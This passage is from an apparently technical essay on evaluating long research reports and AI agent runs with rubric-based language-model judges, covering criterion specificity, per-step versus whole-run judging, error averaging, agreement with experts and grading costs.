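The judges did best with the question-specific criteria, and the 37 shared criteria also beat having no rubric. With coarser criteria, the judges often marked both answers satisfactory, producing many ties. This comparison is the clearest result in favor of finer items. It fits Lin's finding on the Taiwanese exams that a rubric helps mainly by giving the judge information it would otherwise lack.

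However, the bad answers made the task easier for specific criteria. Physicians wrote the good answers, while a language model wrote the bad ones to satisfy criteria for other, randomly chosen questions. Such an answer can be clear and well organized without addressing what the patient asked. Criteria written for the question should detect that, even when general criteria about communication may not. Real reports on buses all share a topic, and the differences between them are usually smaller. Dhole's test doesn't show whether specific criteria would rank two reasonable reports correctly.

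### When the judge sees only part of the work

An evaluator can split up the criteria, the work or both. Splitting up the work can inflate scores, because a judge that sees only one piece may give credit that the whole doesn't deserve.

In the chat-based exams described in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, the turn-by-turn grader gave far more top grades than graders that read the finished transcripts. It often gave full credit for prompted answers, although the rubric reserved full credit for points that students raised without specific prompting. For example, a student who named the participants in a Turing test only after the interviewer asked who takes part should have received only partial credit.

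The researchers reproduced the problem with a simulated student who knew all the material but revealed it only when asked, one fact per question. The turn-by-turn grader gave this student the top grade, while a grader that read the whole transcript gave a grade two levels lower. To get the student to say more, the turn-by-turn grader had passed terms from the model answer to the interviewer, so some of the knowledge it rewarded had come from the interviewer's questions.

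In a small human check, two instructors regraded ten of the transcripts and agreed exactly on six. The turn-by-turn grades were at the lenient end of the range, but one of the instructors was also more generous than the whole-transcript graders. The researchers now plan to base the final grade on the whole transcript and use the turn-by-turn grades only to steer the conversation.

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of grading AI agents that operate a phone. The whole-run judge saw all the screenshots and actions together. The per-step judge saw one screenshot at a time, and an item counted as met if it passed at any step. Both judges used GPT-5.4 Mini and the same rubric items. Four people graded 1,094 items across 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6.

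| | People | Whole-run judge | Per-step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rubric score | 0.70 | not reported | 0.83 |
| Items wrongly passed | | 79 | 188 |
| Agreement with people on items | | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Agreement with people on whole tasks | | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The agreement figures are on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Because the rubric was the same, the number of items can't explain the per-step judge's higher scores. The rule for combining the steps can. Suppose the judge wrongly passes an unmet item with probability $f$ at each step, independently of the other steps. After $n$ steps, the probability that the item has passed at least once is

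$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If $f$ is only 1%, this probability reaches 29% after 34 steps, about the average length of Opus's runs. Under the rule, the agent also keeps credit for work it later undoes.

The same could happen if a judge graded a bus report section by section and passed a subtask whenever any section seemed to complete it. A mention of diesel prices in the introduction might earn credit for the full cost comparison. It's safer to give the judge the whole report for every subtask, or at least all the relevant passages.

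### Which errors average out

Finer grading gives a judge more chances to make mistakes, but the total can still become more accurate if the mistakes are independent. If a judge marks a report down after overlooking a sentence about winter range, then misreads a depot cost in the report's favor, the two errors may cancel. Errors don't cancel when the judge is too generous on every item because the report is well written, since they all raise the score.

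Suppose the judge's error on item $k$ of report $i$ is $c_i + \varepsilon_{ik}$. The shared error $c_i$ affects every item in the report equally, while $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is independent from item to item. If the total is the plain average of $K$ items, the variance of its error is

$$\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{K}$$

For example, suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 5 points and each item's independent error has a standard deviation of 30 points. With one item, the total error has a standard deviation of about 30 points. It falls to 10 points with 12 items and 5.8 with 100, but adding more items can't bring it below 5.

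In *iOSWorld*, the whole-run judge wrongly passed 79 items and wrongly failed 69, so its errors nearly canceled and raised the overall pass rate on items by only about one percentage point. The per-step judge's grades differed from people's on 19% of items, or about 208. It wrongly passed 188 of these and wrongly failed only about 20, which raised the pass rate by about 15 points. Even the whole-run judge's errors canceled less within a single run, where its score differed from the human score by 10 points on average.

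The RAND biology answers also fit the formula. With the list method, the judges' average error fell as the lists got longer, although very few questions had more than 16 items.

Shared errors matter most when they favor some systems over others. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* provides a test of this, because software checked the final answers separately from the judges' rubric scores. After the researchers adjusted for the task and the result of the software check, the AI models' average rubric scores still ranged from 26.8 points below to 11.6 points above what these factors predicted. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 each passed 8 of 72 runs with the same agent software, but their average rubric scores were 46.5% and about 63%.

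Adding judges would do little to change this. Averaging judges' scores removes only errors that differ between them, and the four judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.93. All four judges came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and those two companies' models received the highest rubric scores.

That could be favoritism, but some of the difference may be real. Reviewers who read 75 of the runs found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models often did most of the analysis correctly and failed only at the final decision. A rubric that measures partial progress should give them credit for the correct analysis. Jang and colleagues also looked for judges favoring their own company's models and found none. A Gemini judge passed the runs by OpenAI's models slightly more often than the OpenAI judge did.

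In the biology study, the runs with the highest rubric scores were still more likely to be right. Of the top tenth, 34.2% had the right final answer, compared with 5.9% of all the runs the judges graded. In the middle of the range, higher rubric scores didn't consistently mean more right answers. A large lead in rubric score may therefore help identify which run is more likely to be right, even if a small one doesn't.

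To find shared errors, an evaluator needs an outside check, such as the experts' review that exposed the lenient judge in the petunia task.

### Agreement with experts on long reports

Most of these tests used short answers or agent runs. The NTCIR contest used long reports, but its teams differed in too many ways for the results to show whether grading by criterion agrees better with human scores.

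In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined how well ScholarQA-CS2, an itemized benchmark of computer science research questions, matches expert opinion. A judge checks what share of the required points each report covers, what share of its paragraphs are relevant, and how well the citations support the claims. The total is a plain average of four scores, two of which concern citations.

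Five experts ranked reports from six systems by overall quality, three reports at a time. For individual reports, the rank correlation between the benchmark's scores and the experts' rankings was 0.25, or 0.36 when Hwang and colleagues used only the cases where the experts agreed. For the systems' average scores, the corresponding correlations were at least 0.40 and 0.60. Errors on individual reports partly cancel when scores are averaged over many questions, so the benchmark is more reliable for comparing systems than for choosing between two reports.

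The experts' rankings agreed with each other only 55.0% of the time, and the benchmark agreed with the experts 51.6% of the time. When experts want different things from a report, a judge can't match them much more often than they match each other.

An overall ranking also can't show whether the judge scored each part correctly. An expert might prefer a report for its clear explanations, which aren't among the four scores. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend using overall rankings to check how a benchmark orders systems. To check the part scores, they recommend asking experts about each part separately. For the bus rubric, experts would have to say whether each of the twelve subtasks is done, partly done or missing.

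### What finer grading costs

If each subtask is graded in a separate call, the judge has to read the whole report every time. Grading a 7,500-word bus report on twelve subtasks this way means processing 90,000 words. The average rubric in ResearchRubrics has about 26 items, so grading the same report on each item separately would mean processing about 195,000 words.

The calls are still cheap compared with human grading. In the RAND study, GPT-4.1 graded all 48 biology answers with the single rubric for about $0.16. A research assistant without specialist training took four hours and cost $240. The assistants' average error was 18.7% of the scale, compared with 12.0% for GPT-4.1. Even 22 calls per answer, at the same price per call, would have cost less than $4.

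Expert time costs far more. ResearchRubrics took about 28 hours of human work per prompt, and checking the scores adds to this. In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts needed 45 to 50 minutes to compare three reports and earned an average of $31 an hour, so each comparison cost about $25.

A language model can write the rubric more cheaply than experts can, but it may leave out criteria that experts consider essential. In one HealthBench conversation, a woman in labor at a rural clinic without surgery asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' criteria included specific steps for heavy bleeding and for an umbilical cord that comes out before the baby. The model's criteria covered warning signs and transfer to a hospital but not these steps. By an automatic measure of similarity, the model's rubrics missed 56% of the physicians' criteria on average. Showing the model physicians'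 rubrics for similar questions reduced the share missed to 41%, but also produced more overlapping items, which can give one requirement too much weight.

People still have to check machine-written items. Jang and colleagues had people carry out every task in *iOSWorld* by hand, and 44 of the 175 original tasks needed corrections. Some rubric items had required something the phone could never show.

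A carefully written rubric can also miss valid approaches. Zhang had two language models write full answers to 50 ASQA questions and used these in place of the copied references. The reference-side judges accepted only 16% to 38% of these answers as complete. Nobody had checked the answers, so many may have had gaps, but a judge that looks for everything in one reference will also reject a good answer with a different selection of facts. The spatial biology researchers acknowledge that their fixed answers can similarly exclude valid conclusions they didn't anticipate.

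In the bus rubric, one subtask is to estimate the purchase cost. A report that recommends leasing the buses may not include this estimate and would lose credit, even if its lease figures give the city all the information it needs. An evaluator can look for such cases by having experts read reports that scored low but seem useful. The spatial biology researchers similarly included runs with low rubric scores but correct final answers in their review. If the experts find a valid approach that the rubric doesn't cover, the evaluator can add it to the pass condition, but then has to regrade every report to keep the scores comparable.
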